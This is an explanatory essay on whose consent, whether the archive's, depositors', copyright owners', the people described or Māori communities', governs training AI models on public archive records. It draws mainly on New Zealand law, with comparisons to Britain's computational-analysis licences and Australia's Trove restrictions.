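# Whose consent governs the use of public archives to train AI models

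## What public archives hold and how records become training data

A public archive is a state-run or state-funded institution that keeps records for the long term. National archives keep government papers. Much of what follows also applies to national libraries, state museums and public broadcasters, which keep newspapers, photographs, manuscripts and sound recordings. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models have recently become interested in all of these collections. Models learn from examples, and some developers turned to library systems when free online material began to run short, according to *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material* in the student newspaper The Tulane Hullabaloo. Leo Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's libraries, described requests for unpublished letters, photographic archives and oral histories.

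It is unsettled whose consent a developer needs before using material from public archives to train a model. Officials collected much of this material from people who had little choice, long before anyone imagined a machine that learns from text.

### What the archives hold

The holdings of New Zealand's national archive give a fair idea of the range of records in public archives. Archives New Zealand, in *He aha kei a mātou* ("What we have"), counts more than six million records dating from about 1840 to the recent past, including immigration and citizenship files, divorce and bankruptcy cases, wills, coroners' inquests, school archives, police and prison records, health and mental health records, survey plans, and the films of a government film unit. When a government agency has finished with a record, its staff assess whether it has lasting value and, if so, transfer it to the archive.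 The archive has only 3 to 4 per cent of all the records the New Zealand government has ever created. The papers of private people and community groups go instead to libraries and collecting archives, often under an agreement with the depositor.

The National Library of New Zealand runs Papers Past, a free website of digitised newspapers, magazines, letters and diaries. Its newspapers include Māori-language titles, which Scoop's *Historic South Island and Māori newspapers on Papers Past* traces to an earlier online collection at the University of Waikato. Ingrid Mason of the National Museum of Australia mentioned that the museum was starting to digitise a card catalogue of very sensitive First Nations information. She was writing in *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (GLAM means galleries, libraries, archives and museums), an email thread that Padilla (2026) began.

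The people described in records rarely wrote them. A coroner's inquest is about someone who is dead. A psychiatric file holds the doctor's view of a patient who may have been hospitalized against their will. The archive's Auckland office keeps records of the poll tax that the colony charged Chinese immigrants, none of whom entered the register in order to be remembered.

The minute books of the Māori Land Court are a harder case because the people in them spoke for themselves, and did so for a purpose. Parliament set up the court in 1865 to decide who owned land that Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, held under their own custom, and to issue Crown titles for it. Witnesses recited their whakapapa, or genealogy, to prove their right to a block. Clerks recorded the evidence in English, and most relied on interpreters. Claimants paid for each hearing and for the survey, and any fees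 they could not pay became a charge on the land. Not everyone with an interest in the land attended the hearings. Archives New Zealand, in *Te Kooti Whenua Māori*, warns researchers that witnesses wanted to keep or acquire land and that their evidence may not be accurate.

Grant Phillipson, quoted by UNESCO Memory of the World New Zealand, describes the minute books as a repository of the oral histories and whakapapa of most Māori tribes, much of which would otherwise have disappeared. The witnesses agreed to tell a court who their ancestors were, knowing that they could lose the land if they stayed silent. It is a stretch to read that as agreement to anything else. A tribe could not solve the problem by asking the archive to withhold only the minute books, because whakapapa also appear in other departments' files, as Archives New Zealand notes in *Ngā āwhina rapu whakapapa*.

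### One page, from the shelf to the model

A provincial newspaper page from 1895 might carry the local court news, including the names of the people fined that week.

A technician scans a record to produce an image, and the library then runs optical character recognition, software that recognises the shapes of the letters and saves them as text. The text sometimes contains errors, and the National Library of New Zealand, in *Text Corrections New Feature For Papers Past*, invited readers to correct them. Handwritten pages, such as those in a minute book, need a model trained on handwriting samples that people have transcribed. These models usually do worst on names, because the surrounding words give little help.

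The library then publishes the image and the text, and offers the text of older newspapers in bulk. As of March 2025, the bulk files covered 117 newspapers, all published before 1905, with the full text but no page images, according to Lovell-Smith's *Papers Past Open Data*. The National Library of New Zealand's *Copyright and re-use* notice states that, to the best of the responsible department's knowledge, the material is out of copyright in New Zealand and anyone there can copy it without copyright restrictions. The terms cover copyright, attribution and liability but contain nothing about the people in the court column.

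Developers usually get archive pages through a web crawler, a program that automatically visits public pages and copies them. *Publishing cultural heritage in the age of AI* (2025), a paper from the European think tank Open Future, identifies large-scale crawling as the main way heritage material reaches AI developers. Some developers run their own crawlers, and others use collections compiled by someone else. The best known is Common Crawl, a very large free copy of parts of the web. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to and leans heavily towards English, so it is less likely to include sites connected with digitally marginalised communities. If that is right, a community that puts its recordings on its own little-visited site is probably less exposed than one whose recordings are on a national library's platform.

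Bulk download is simpler still, since the library has already packaged the files. Where material is not online, the developer needs a contract with the institution. A company may offer to pay for scanning in return for the right to train on the scans. Lo (2026) argues in *Memory Without Origin* that archives should judge the scanning and the training rights separately, because scanning clears a backlog once while training rights keep gaining value. Lo also warns that an ordinary scanning agreement already permits training if it lets the contractor keep copies and sets no limit on later use, perhaps without anyone at the archive having noticed.

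Crawlers collect records without requesting permission, and a bulk download requires at most accepting the terms. Only a contract involves negotiation, and only between the company and the archive.

Developers then clean, reformat and filter the text, discarding much of it, typically duplicates and gibberish. A badly scanned page may well be lost at this stage. Developers also remove material that could make a model's output harmful. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in for researchers who study it, so anyone training a language model on the data has to take it out. Because the filtering is based on quality and harm, a page that someone would have refused to share passes through as easily as any other. Open Future points out that developers usually collect the data only once and can then reuse it for many training runs. If an archive later changes its terms, the change therefore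 affects only future collection.

To train a model, the developer's software cuts the text into short pieces and has the model guess each piece from those before it. When a guess is poor, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that guess a little better. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of data. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a few hundred hours of transcribed radio so that it handles a particular language better. After either procedure, the court column has helped set weights that nobody can read as they would a newspaper, and developers have no reliable way to remove its influence.

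### Sorting and searching with AI

Archives also use AI themselves, and much of that use differs from training a model on records. The Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists*, written for the profession in Britain and Ireland, separate task-specific AI, which might classify records or flag personal details, from generative AI, which summarises records and answers questions about them. The guidelines single out retrieval-augmented generation as particularly relevant. When a user asks a question, a program looks up documents and passes them to a model, which uses them to produce an answer. The documents stay in the document store, and the model's weights do not change.

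Archives New Zealand's *Archives in the cloud* (2024) describes a trial of AI for sorting government records, which the agency ran between February and July 2022. The Chief Archivist estimated that sorting the backlog of digital files in government offices by hand would probably take hundreds of years. For the trial, the Ministry for Primary Industries supplied about 1,400 records from the late 1990s about preparing its computers for the year 2000. Officials had already sorted these by hand under the rules for keeping or destroying files, so the systems had correct answers to learn from. Amazon's cloud division and a partner of Microsoft each built a system free of charge. The Microsoft partner's system sorted 35 to 45 per cent of files correctly after training on 100 documents and 75 to 85 per cent after 1,000. The fifth version of Amazon's system reached 88 per cent.

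Two other results matter more for consent. Amazon's system found about 89,000 pieces of personal information, such as addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts, in 1,277 documents about a computer bug. The trial also tried to find material of interest to Māori, as part of the archive's duties under te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. The systems could detect a word or the name of an iwi (tribe) but could not determine whether the document was relevant. *Tikanga*, Māori custom, might appear hundreds of times with a different relevance each time. The archive concluded that Māori would have to lead in deciding which kinds of information were of interest.

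Both companies trained models on the ministry's records. But a model that only assigns files to categories has a narrow use, and an archive that runs the model can delete it.

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tested AI on its records without training a model on them. In *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?*, Watkins and Twist describe giving OpenAI's software the museum's retention rules and having it match catalogue entries to them, on the understanding that OpenAI would neither keep the entries nor train on them. They first consulted the museum's curator of mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) and left out fields such as associated people and places. The system invented categories until they simplified the rules. It then succeeded about 75 per cent of the time and cost about NZ$12 per thousand records. They still dropped it, because two similar-looking categories could send a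 record to different institutions, and they did not think a machine should make that choice.

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) bases its limits on whether the archive keeps control of how its records are used. Under the protocol, searching records, or training a small model that the archive can shut down, is acceptable in principle. Training a general-purpose commercial model is unacceptable unless the developer can trace outputs to particular items and the archive keeps an enforceable right to stop further use. For doubtful cases, the *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) lists five questions, and a single "yes" or "unknown" puts the request on the stricter path meant for training. One question is whether the tool sends material to a server outside the institution's control. This test is blunt, but an archive cannot see what happens on such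 a server. Te Papa's experiment would apparently have failed the test, though no training took place.

Training an AI model on archival records calls for more caution than letting it search them, because permission to search can be withdrawn. If a family objects, the archive removes the record from the index, and later answers no longer draw on it. Permission to train hardly counts unless it comes beforehand, because a later refusal can't take full effect.

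This argument is about reversibility, but a person in the records may care more about exposure. Someone whose grandfather appears in the court column might reasonably mind a search tool more than a language model, because the tool finds the name in a second and cites the page, while the model may never mention it. Archives also cannot cleanly allow one and refuse the other. Open Future observes that in a website's logs, a crawler gathering training data is often hard to tell from an AI assistant fetching a page for a reader, and blocking both shuts out the reader.

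### Whose permission

Four parties may claim that a developer needs their agreement: the archive, which decides what to open and publish; any depositor whose conditions the archive accepted; the copyright owner; and the person the record describes. The National Library of New Zealand tells users in *Te whakamahi rauemi a Papers Past* that it cannot give permission for items still in copyright, even though anyone can read them on its site. The claim of the person described is about privacy and doesn't depend on who wrote the record.

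The last is the community the record comes from. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made this claim at an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Craig treats information as a living taonga, a treasure that people look after rather than own, and objects to giving it to companies that "don't care about us". Lo counts respecting a community's right to decide as an obligation separate from the donor's consent and the institution's control. Even Padilla, who finds the case against tight archival control more persuasive, would keep exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories.

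Archives, rights holders, the people recorded and their descendants can disagree about whether a record should be used for training. The Dutch national library is happy for AI developers to use its public-domain holdings, but publishers let it put in-copyright newspapers online only for private use and research. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, wrote that large commercial companies seem to have crawled some of those newspapers anyway. GPT-NL's developers, who are building a government-backed Dutch language model, asked for permission first and got less material. If an archive supplies copies of a minute book from 1870, the witnesses are long dead, and perhaps only their descendants would object. A family might be glad for a grandmother's radio interviews to help a model learn her language, but find that the broadcaster owns the recordings and will not release them.

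## Access conditions set by archives and their depositors

Other people's consent is of little use to an AI developer until a record is open to the public. In New Zealand, permission to open a record mostly comes from the government agency that controls it. Under the *Public Records Act 2005*, the agency decides whether the public may see the record, and the archive carries out that decision. The Act's text, which the Parliamentary Counsel Office last updated in June 2026, contains nothing about AI.

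### How a record becomes open

Agencies must normally transfer their records to the control of the Chief Archivist after 25 years. By then the head of the agency must have classified them as open access or restricted access. Under section 44 of the Act, a record must be open unless the agency head finds good reasons to restrict it or another law requires the agency to withhold it. To restrict a record, the agency head consults the Chief Archivist and either closes it for a set period or allows access on conditions, which the archive must follow. The agency head can change the classification at any time.

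The Act doesn't define "good reasons". Archives New Zealand's *Te uru ki ngā whakataunga* ("Access decisions") gives agencies typical restriction periods: 25 years for unpublished Cabinet papers, 70 for detailed employment records or applications for financial assistance, and 100 for child welfare files, medical records and police incident files. Adoption records can stay closed indefinitely. The guide advises staff to restrict sparingly and, where they can, to make one decision for a whole series of related records. Someone making one decision for a long run of departmental correspondence could easily miss a letter that a family would want closed.

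All these periods are estimates of how long reading a record could cause harm. When the period ends, the record opens to everyone, and the agency head never has to consider uses other than reading.

The people described in the records have almost no part in the decision. The guide's first step is for agencies to consult the staff who create, use or manage the records. According to Kōnae's *What format will Archives New Zealand give me records in?*, a guide for people seeking their own files, people who grew up in state care need the controlling agency's permission to see a restricted care record held at the archive, but not if they ask the agency for it directly. A family that thinks a record should have stayed closed cannot appeal under the Act. Only the heads of public offices and local councils can appeal, and only on other matters, such as a refusal to delay a transfer.

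The Act makes some provision for Māori in recognition of the Crown's responsibilities under te Tiriti. The Chief Archivist must have processes for consulting Māori. At least two members of the Archives Council, which has up to seven members and advises the Minister, must know tikanga. The Minister may also approve a repository run by an iwi or hapū (subtribe) to hold public records. But the agency head still decides on access. An approved repository holds the records, while the Chief Archivist keeps control of them and can set conditions to maintain public access or order the records moved elsewhere. An iwi could therefore look after its ancestors' testimony without gaining any power under the Act to close it.

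Māori have had more influence on the general rules than on particular records. *The Archives New Zealand Access Standard* reports that the working party for the archive's 2001 standard included Māori as well as experts in privacy and freedom of information law. The archive's current guide includes a question for agency staff about whether any of the records are taonga. Its table of common reasons for restriction lists legal privilege, commerce, confidentiality, privacy, security and statute, but not culture. The phrase "good reasons" is probably broad enough to cover a file full of whakapapa, but the official would have to recognise whakapapa as a reason without finding it in the table.

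### What a reader may do with an open record

Section 47 of the Act requires whoever holds an open record to let members of the public inspect it, free of charge, as soon as is reasonably practicable after they ask. Access does not depend on who they are or why they want the record. Section 48 allows the Chief Archivist to give written authority to copy or publish an open record "on any conditions that the Chief Archivist thinks appropriate". Section 49 allows the Chief Archivist to prohibit access or copying, but only to preserve a record or while staff are classifying, repairing or otherwise treating it.

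On this wording, a right to inspect probably doesn't include a right to copy a million pages for training. If it did, nobody would need the authority that section 48 provides. A developer could answer that section 48 doesn't forbid unauthorised copying, and that the short list of grounds in section 49 implies copying is otherwise allowed. Archives New Zealand's guidance would support that argument. *Te āhei a te iwi whānui ki ngā mōhiohio me ngā mauhanga* (2024) ("Public access to information and records") describes open access as having no restrictions on "availability and use", applies it to databases, and encourages agencies to release machine-readable data that is simple to reuse. But the guidance is advice to agencies and can't override the Act, so the narrower reading of inspection seems better.

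If it is right, the Chief Archivist could already allow bulk copying on condition that nobody trains a model on the copies. The government could also make regulations under section 63 on how the public uses records in the archive, without a new Act. Neither would deter a large company much, since the maximum fine for an organisation that breaches the Act is $10,000. The Chief Archivist would also be more exposed to political pressure here than elsewhere, because the Act protects the office from ministerial direction on matters such as authorising the destruction of records, but not under section 48.

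Archives New Zealand's *Ngā aratohu mō te taiwhanga pānui* ("Reading room guidelines") gives readers advance permission to photograph open records with their own cameras, with the flash off. Tripods, photographic lights and personal scanners need separate permission. Readers can order up to five records at a time, according to Archives New Zealand's *Haere ki ō mātou rūma pānui* ("Visit our reading rooms"). These rules protect fragile paper and also slow bulk copying, but they don't cover what readers do with their photographs afterwards.

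Crown copyright covers most of Archives New Zealand's holdings, and the archive's guide *Te tārua me te whakahua pūranga* ("Copying and citing archives") says readers usually need permission to publish copies, whether in a book, in a film or on a website. That rule fits training poorly, because a company can train a model on ten thousand photographed pages without publishing any of them. The rule also doesn't apply to records that the archive has digitised and put online. Anyone may republish those without asking, under a Creative Commons licence. Records are therefore easiest to copy in bulk, and have the fewest conditions attached, once the archive has put them online.

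### Records on deposit

Under section 42 of the Act, the Chief Archivist may accept private records that complement the government's own, such as those of people significant in the country's history. Depositors keep ownership and control of their records unless they agree otherwise in writing. They can also agree with the Chief Archivist on conditions for access, copying and publication, and the Crown must comply with those conditions.

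Conditions negotiated with a depositor come closer to real consent than anything else in the Act, because a particular person agrees to them before the archive opens anything and can refuse to deposit. A donor depositing papers now could rule out machine learning.

Older agreements are harder to interpret. If a donor in the 1980s allowed "research", an archivist has to guess whether that covers a university training a language model, or a company's research department doing the same. The donor may be dead, and the heirs may disagree. A condition also binds only the Crown and its agents, so it doesn't bind a visitor who photographs the letters and shares the images. Donors usually make decisions for other people too, because a box of someone's correspondence consists largely of letters from friends and relatives who did not sign the agreement.

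Oral history archives come closer to getting consent from the right people. The Ministry for Culture and Heritage, which runs the website NZHistory, holds signed forms from everyone whose oral history interview appears there, giving the ministry the right to publish. The full recordings are at the Alexander Turnbull Library in Wellington, subject to any conditions on their use. Few of the speakers can have imagined, when they signed, that a company might use their voices to train a speech model. A company seeking permission today would ask the ministry, which owns the copyright, rather than the speakers.

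### Terms on the website

Archives New Zealand sets different conditions for visitors to its website and visitors to its reading room. In June 2026, the website's terms of use did not mention AI, automated collection or bulk copying. The archive reserves the right to block access if it detects signs of an attempt to breach security or cause damage, which would cover a crawler that crashed the site but probably not one that worked slowly. It also accepts no responsibility for how people reuse public records.

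DigitalNZ, a search service that the National Library runs across many institutions' collections, is in much the same position. As of March 2026, DigitalNZ's *Terms of use* require users to follow each content owner's licence but have no clause on AI or crawling. They bar commercial use of its search tools and services, although separate terms cover commercial use of its metadata (the descriptions of items). The library can suspend anyone whose use it finds unacceptable and aims to kōrero (talk) with them first, which is hard when a crawler's operator is unknown. The last entry in the library's log of changes to the terms, from June 2025, records the closure of an unrelated service.

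DigitalNZ considers visitors to its site legally bound from their first use, and Archives New Zealand counts continued use as acceptance of any new terms. It is doubtful how well this binds a company that collects material with a program that never shows the terms to a person, and that may have no office in New Zealand. A court might decide that the company knew about the terms and carried on regardless. The archive would still have to identify the company and sue it, and its terms currently have no clause about training.

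In its guide to reuse, DigitalNZ advises users to check the copyright status of culturally important content and to seek permission from its creator or from the originating iwi, hapū or whānau (extended family) before copying and distributing it. But its search filters, which sort items into categories such as "Share", "Modify" and "Use commercially", deal only with copyright, so they don't show which of the items marked as suitable for commercial use call for consulting an iwi.

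### Britain's licence for computational analysis

Britain's National Archives publishes court judgments through its Find Case Law service. The ordinary licence lets anyone read them, quote them and build them into commercial products, but computational analysis requires a separate, free licence. The National Archives' *When you need permission* defines computational analysis as programmatic searching in bulk to identify, extract or enrich what the records contain, and gives AI training as an example. Downloading judgments one at a time as needed doesn't count. The requirement depends on how the records are used, so universities need the licence as well as software companies.

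The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* lists all 29 questions on the application. Applicants must say whether they will focus on particular people, whether they will anonymise individuals first, and whether they intend to produce fully automated legal advice. They must also write a short public statement of purpose and explain how they will meet nine principles that the Ministry of Justice drew up in 2023, covering matters such as bias, privacy and the dignity of the courts. The "discoverability" principle is based on the difference between publicly available and readily available information. Anyone may read a judgment, but The National Archives keeps the text of judgments out of search engines, and licensees must do the same. The application has no question about whether anyone named in the judgments agreed.

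The National Archives rarely refuses a licence. By April 2025 it had granted 34 transactional licences and six research and development licences and had refused one application, according to its *Find case law licenses*. Transactional licences last five years. Research and development licences last one year and are for riskier projects that still fit the principles. The refused applicant wanted to let members of the public ask whether a named person had a record of serious crime and get a yes-or-no answer. The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences* gives three reasons for the refusal. The tool might undermine the law on the rehabilitation of offenders, it might well return wrong answers, and because the collection is incomplete, a "no" would not show that the person had no such record.

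Yet the licensees include Liga Zakon, which planned to show users when the same person appeared in different judgments. That is fairly similar to the tool that the National Archives refused. The Archives seems to have objected less to exposing people than to using software to draw conclusions about them.

Enforcement depends heavily on good faith. The National Archives keeps a list of licences and their expiry dates, and emails licensees when a court has a judgment taken down, so that they can remove it too. Its account of how it monitors compliance includes no inspections. If it ends a licence, the template in its *Re-use of Court Judgments and Tribunal Decisions* (2024) requires the licensee to return or erase every copy of the judgments and certify any erasure. The template has no equivalent duty for models already trained on them. One licensee, the law firm Mishcon de Reya, said it would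 train small language models on the judgments and openly release the models, which nobody could then recall.

The licence also depends on the Crown's ownership of copyright and database right in the judgments, so an archive could not simply copy the arrangement for newspapers whose copyright has expired. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, the current version of the ordinary licence, does not affect copyright exceptions, so someone whose analysis falls within an exception may not need permission. Version 2.0 extends the ordinary licence to court hearing lists and similar data, which users may keep for no more than two years. Those already using judgments under the first version keep its terms, which also excluded computational analysis.

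The courts have since adopted the same approach. In July 2026 HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS, 2026) published guidance on a licence for computational analysis of the hearing lists it puts online. The guidance defines computational analysis as bulk processing at a scale that requires a machine, and excludes work that a person does by hand, however many records are involved. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment to a panel chaired by a judge, according to a minister's letter reproduced by Beyond the Vote (2026). The Law Gazette reports that a company can get a one-year experimental licence, which doesn't allow it to release anything to the public, or a three-year licence for commercial products. High-risk uses, including profiling individual judges, qualify only for the experimental licence. HMCTS bases its power to license restricted details, such as the names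 of parties, on the Lord Chancellor's duty to run the courts, so it doesn't need to rely on copyright.

Since 2020, a company called Courtsdesk had been repackaging court data for journalists under an agreement with HMCTS. In February 2026, a minister told Parliament that the company had passed private and legally sensitive information to an outside AI company, as Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 11th February 2026* (2026) records. The problem came to light while officials were negotiating a new data licence with Courtsdesk and others. The minister said the company accepted that it had breached its agreement (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 10th February 2026*, 2026). Courtsdesk's legitimate purpose and signed agreement did not keep the data from reaching a third party. But the agreement gave the government grounds to act afterwards, which is more than an archive has against an anonymous crawler.

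### Australia, and the copies already made

The National Library of Australia restricts bulk use more tightly but with less explanation. Its website Trove offers millions of digitised items, including newspapers, and an API through which programs can request data. The library's *Trove API Terms of Use* let holders of API keys reuse metadata but require written permission for any activity the terms don't list. In February 2025 the library cancelled the keys of Tim Sherratt, a historian whose GLAM Workbench tools had helped researchers use Trove for 15 years. The library objected that the tools downloaded full text as well as metadata, according to Information Age's *National library cracks down on public data access*. Library executives cited data governance and told Sherratt that the online world had changed.

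Researchers who want full text through the Trove API must now negotiate an "exemption agreement", as Sherratt (2025) warned colleagues in *Trove API keys*. GLAM Workbench's *Trove API v3* records that Sherratt stopped working on Trove as a result, complaining that the library had consulted nobody and would not explain which uses of full text were acceptable. Britain's form is long, but applicants can read the questions before they apply.

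Neither of the two Australian institutions gives outside developers a clear rule in its published statement on AI. The National Library of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, from April 2026, lists Indigenous data sovereignty among the things the library will consider in its own use of AI. The National Archives of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement*, from January 2026, covers staff use, such as summarising open documents. The library's general *Terms and conditions* require permission for any use of its online services that they don't mention. Read literally, that includes AI training, but it also includes many harmless uses.

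Cancelling the key restricted a registered historian whose purposes were public, but it didn't stop crawlers, which don't need a key. It also didn't affect text that people had already downloaded. In New Zealand, an agency head can close an open record at any time, but this doesn't affect downloaded copies either. The British archive can at least email its licensees when a judgment is taken down, because it knows who they are. People can get New Zealand's bulk newspaper files without applying, so the library may not know whom to tell.

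The Act also stops applying to a public record once an agency sells it with the Chief Archivist's authority, under a section that Parliament added in June 2026. The record becomes the buyer's property. The Chief Archivist must give at least 30 days' notice before authorising the sale, and the agency may have to provide a copy for the archive.

### Equal access for every user

Archivists have good reason to be wary of asking readers what they want a record for. Government records include evidence against the government, and if staff could weigh people's purposes, they could turn away a journalist or someone suing a ministry and call it careful stewardship. On this view, a company that wants to train a model has the same claim to an open record as a family historian. Sherratt made a similar objection when he described the Australian library as "gatekeeper to every use" of its digitised newspapers.

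There is also a practical argument that restrictions work best on people who identify themselves and ask, while large companies can afford lawyers or may already have the data. Padilla recommended "AI and The False Promise of Control", a post by Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, and noted how fundamentally it differed from the University of Virginia's protocol. Information Age reports that the US National Archives expressly approves the use of its API for bulk downloads, and that the images are generally in the public domain.

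Critics reply that opening records to readers never meant allowing anyone to copy them in bulk. *The Scraping Problem* (2026), published in GLAMorous AI, a newsletter for cultural institutions, quotes the researchers Colavizza and Jaillant: "Collections as data are not collections for scraping." It objects that commercial developers are taking publicly funded collections without consent, compensation or consultation. The complaint about money is weaker than the one about consent. Companies profit from public roads too, but the people in the records didn't choose to be there, and the difficulty of finding them used to protect them somewhat.

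Equal access also doesn't require an archive to allow every use. In the reading room, anyone may use a camera, but everyone must ask before using a personal scanner. The British licence applies the same idea to software. Oxford and LexisNexis both need a licence, but someone reading a single judgment doesn't.

That answers the charge of discrimination between users better than the fear of gatekeeping. Once users have to fill in a form, officials must judge what applicants say they will do, and they can judge badly or for the wrong reasons. An archive can reduce that risk by publishing its criteria and refusals and allowing appeals. The HMCTS scheme includes an appeal route. In New Zealand, section 48 lets the Chief Archivist set any conditions they think appropriate and provides neither criteria nor an appeal. Even in Britain, the National Archives explained its one refusal in response to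 a freedom of information request.

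## Copyright and the public domain

Britain's licence for analysing court judgments depends on Crown copyright, and copyright is an exclusive right to copy a work. Under New Zealand's *Copyright Act 1994*, anyone other than the owner needs a licence to copy a work, issue copies to the public, perform it, put it online or adapt it, unless an exception applies. Copyright doesn't require registration, so a letter of complaint is protected just as a novel is.

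Copyright lasts for a set term. Copyright Licensing New Zealand explains in *Duration of Copyright* that a work then passes into the public domain and people may use it without asking permission. Some official documents are in the public domain from the start, because Parliament decided that nobody should own copyright in them.

Public-domain status means only that nobody holds an exclusive right to copy a work, and it can arise without anyone's consent. The early minutes of the Māori Land Court are in the public domain because the clerks worked for the Crown and the Crown's copyright expired, not because any witness released them.

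People also use "in the public domain" to mean only that information is publicly available. A letter that an archive has put online is easy to find but may still be in copyright. The official papers in an adoption file from 1925 are out of copyright, yet the file can stay closed indefinitely.

### New Zealand's terms

Copyright in a text ends 50 years after the end of the year in which its author died. If nobody can identify the author by reasonable inquiry, the 50 years usually run from when someone first lawfully made the work available to the public. Copyright in a sound recording lasts 50 years from its making, or from its release if that happened within those 50 years.

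Most of these terms will soon be 20 years longer. New Zealand promised the change in trade agreements with the European Union and the United Kingdom, and has until 1 May 2028 to make it. The minister wanted to make it sooner, according to *Policy decisions on copyright including free trade agreement obligations* (2026), a Cabinet paper released by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. Without an earlier change, copyright in well-known singles from 1977, such as Dragon's "April Sun in Cuba", will expire at the end of 2027. The law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts noted in June 2026, in *New Zealand Copyright Act changes to watch*, that the effect on existing works was still unclear.

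A longer term gives copyright owners 20 more years to refuse developers permission. The people a record describes gain nothing unless they own the copyright.

The extension also leaves archives with more "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify or find. To offset this, Cabinet agreed to let non-profit galleries, libraries, archives and museums use orphan works for non-commercial purposes after a reasonably diligent search for the owner. They will also be able to digitise some works no longer on sale. The Cabinet paper argues that New Zealanders now expect online access.

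The exception covers the archive but not a company that copies the archive's website. In practice, though, once the archive puts a letter online, crawlers can reach it for the first time, and its missing copyright owner is unlikely to complain.

The Crown owns the copyright in works by its employees, and that copyright lasts 100 years from the end of the year in which they made the work. Until 1995 the term was 50 years, and the longer term didn't revive copyright that had already expired. According to DigitalNZ's *Copyright terms and the Public Domain in New Zealand* (2025), Crown works made before 1944 are free to copy, while those made in 1945 stay in copyright until 2046. Crown copyright won't expire on any more government records before then.

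Section 27 of New Zealand's Copyright Act lists the official documents that have no copyright, whatever their date. They include bills, Acts, regulations, parliamentary debates, select committee reports, the judgments of courts and tribunals, and the reports of royal commissions and other official inquiries. New Zealand therefore couldn't rely on copyright to license judgments as Britain does.

The rule serves a good purpose, since people should be able to copy the law that binds them. It also covers *Whanaketia*, the 2024 final report of the royal commission on abuse in state and faith-based care. The report contains accounts that survivors gave so that the country would know what happened to them. Anyone may copy it, and copyright law gives the survivors no say over whether a company trains a model on it. Section 27 probably doesn't cover their separate witness statements, because those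 are not "reports".

Open licences fall between full copyright and none. Agencies follow the New Zealand Government Open Access and Licensing framework (NZGOAL), and often release Crown works under a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt them if they credit the source. The government hasn't decided whether developers may train on copyright works, according to the Cabinet paper on copyright. That paper has a Creative Commons licence, so people may train on it if they credit it.

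### Four records

A newspaper from 1880 is an easy case because neither a developer nor the library needs a licence to copy it in New Zealand, whether the page carries shipping news or a chief's letter to the editor. Unsigned articles lost protection 50 years after publication. A reporter who was 20 in 1880 would have had to live past 110 for copyright in a signed article to survive today.

In August 1960, the senior official Jack Hunn finished a report on the Department of Maori Affairs that sorted Māori into three groups according to how far they had taken up Pākehā (European) ways of living. Crown copyright in the report lasts until the end of 2060. The Intellectual Property Office of New Zealand, in its guide *Crown copyright*, advises people who want to copy a Crown work to ask the agency that created it, and to ask separately about photographs or diagrams that belong to someone else.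 A company that wanted to train a model on the report would therefore ask the government, and not the people Hunn sorted into groups, who own no rights in it.

Crown copyright could still help iwi. The state owns the copyright in most of what its officials wrote after 1944, and could refuse to license it for training, or license it only where the iwi concerned agreed. Britain does something similar with judgments. Restricting licences in this way would require a change of policy, because NZGOAL encourages agencies to use open licences, and it would not protect nineteenth-century records.

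A private letter in a government file belongs to the department, but the copyright belongs to the writer and then to the writer's heirs. Suppose a widow wrote to a department about her pension in 1955 and 1964 and died in 1970, and nobody published either letter. Copyright in the 1955 letter ended in 2020. The 1964 letter stays in copyright until the end of 2045, because transitional rules protect unpublished works made between April 1963 and the end of 1994 for 75 years after the author's death if the author also died in that period. An anonymous letter in the same file will not enter the public domain before 2046.

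A developer who wanted to use both letters would need permission for one of them, from grandchildren who may not know it exists. The widow was writing about her own life, but if a neighbour had written to report her to the child welfare office, the copyright in that letter would belong to the neighbour's heirs and not to her.

In New Zealand, one rule lets an owner's wishes outlast copyright. According to DigitalNZ, when the owner of an unpublished work gives it to an institution with conditions on publication, those conditions remain enforceable after the copyright expires. The rule doesn't cover photographs and is of little use for letters that people simply posted to a department. Training a model on a letter also may not count as publishing it.

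For the last record, suppose an oral historian taped an interview with an elder in 1976 and never released it. The Copyright Act treats the person who made the arrangements for a recording as its author. If someone else commissioned and paid for it, that person owns the copyright, although Cabinet has agreed to drop this rule and make the creator the first owner. The elder would not be the owner under either the current rule or the proposed one. Copyright in this tape ends on 31 December 2026, after which nobody needs the historian's licence to copy the sound.

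Copyright in the elder's words is separate from copyright in the recording. The Act now treats spoken words as a literary work once someone records them, with or without the speaker's consent. Someone interviewed today would probably own copyright in what they said, unless they signed it over. For a tape from 1976, authorship depends on the law at the time, so the elder's claim is doubtful. A speaker can therefore have no control under copyright law, either while the recordist owns the copyright or after the recording enters the public domain.

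The Act's provision on folk songs comes a little closer to requiring consent. Certain archives may record a song without infringing copyright in its words or music if the words are unpublished and their author is unknown, provided no performer forbids it. An old waiata (song) whose composer nobody can name would qualify, but the Act gives the hapū whose song it is no say.

### The Papers Past files

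The bulk newspaper files from Papers Past are an example of an institution carefully releasing material after copyright has expired. The library's copyright notice gives the dataset's range as 1839 to 1903. The cut-off moves forward as the library adds material, normally each March. The 2024 release stopped before 1903 and the 2025 release before 1905, as Lovell-Smith records in the government's data catalogue. The delay of about 120 years seems sensible, because a reporter aged 25 in 1904 who lived to 95 would have died in 1974, and copyright in the reporter's work would have ended in 2024.

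The National Library of New Zealand's assurance about copyright covers only New Zealand, and copyright terms differ in other countries. Anyone who adapts the data should credit it with set wording and, where practicable, a link. A developer could include this credit in a model's documentation, but not in everything the model writes.

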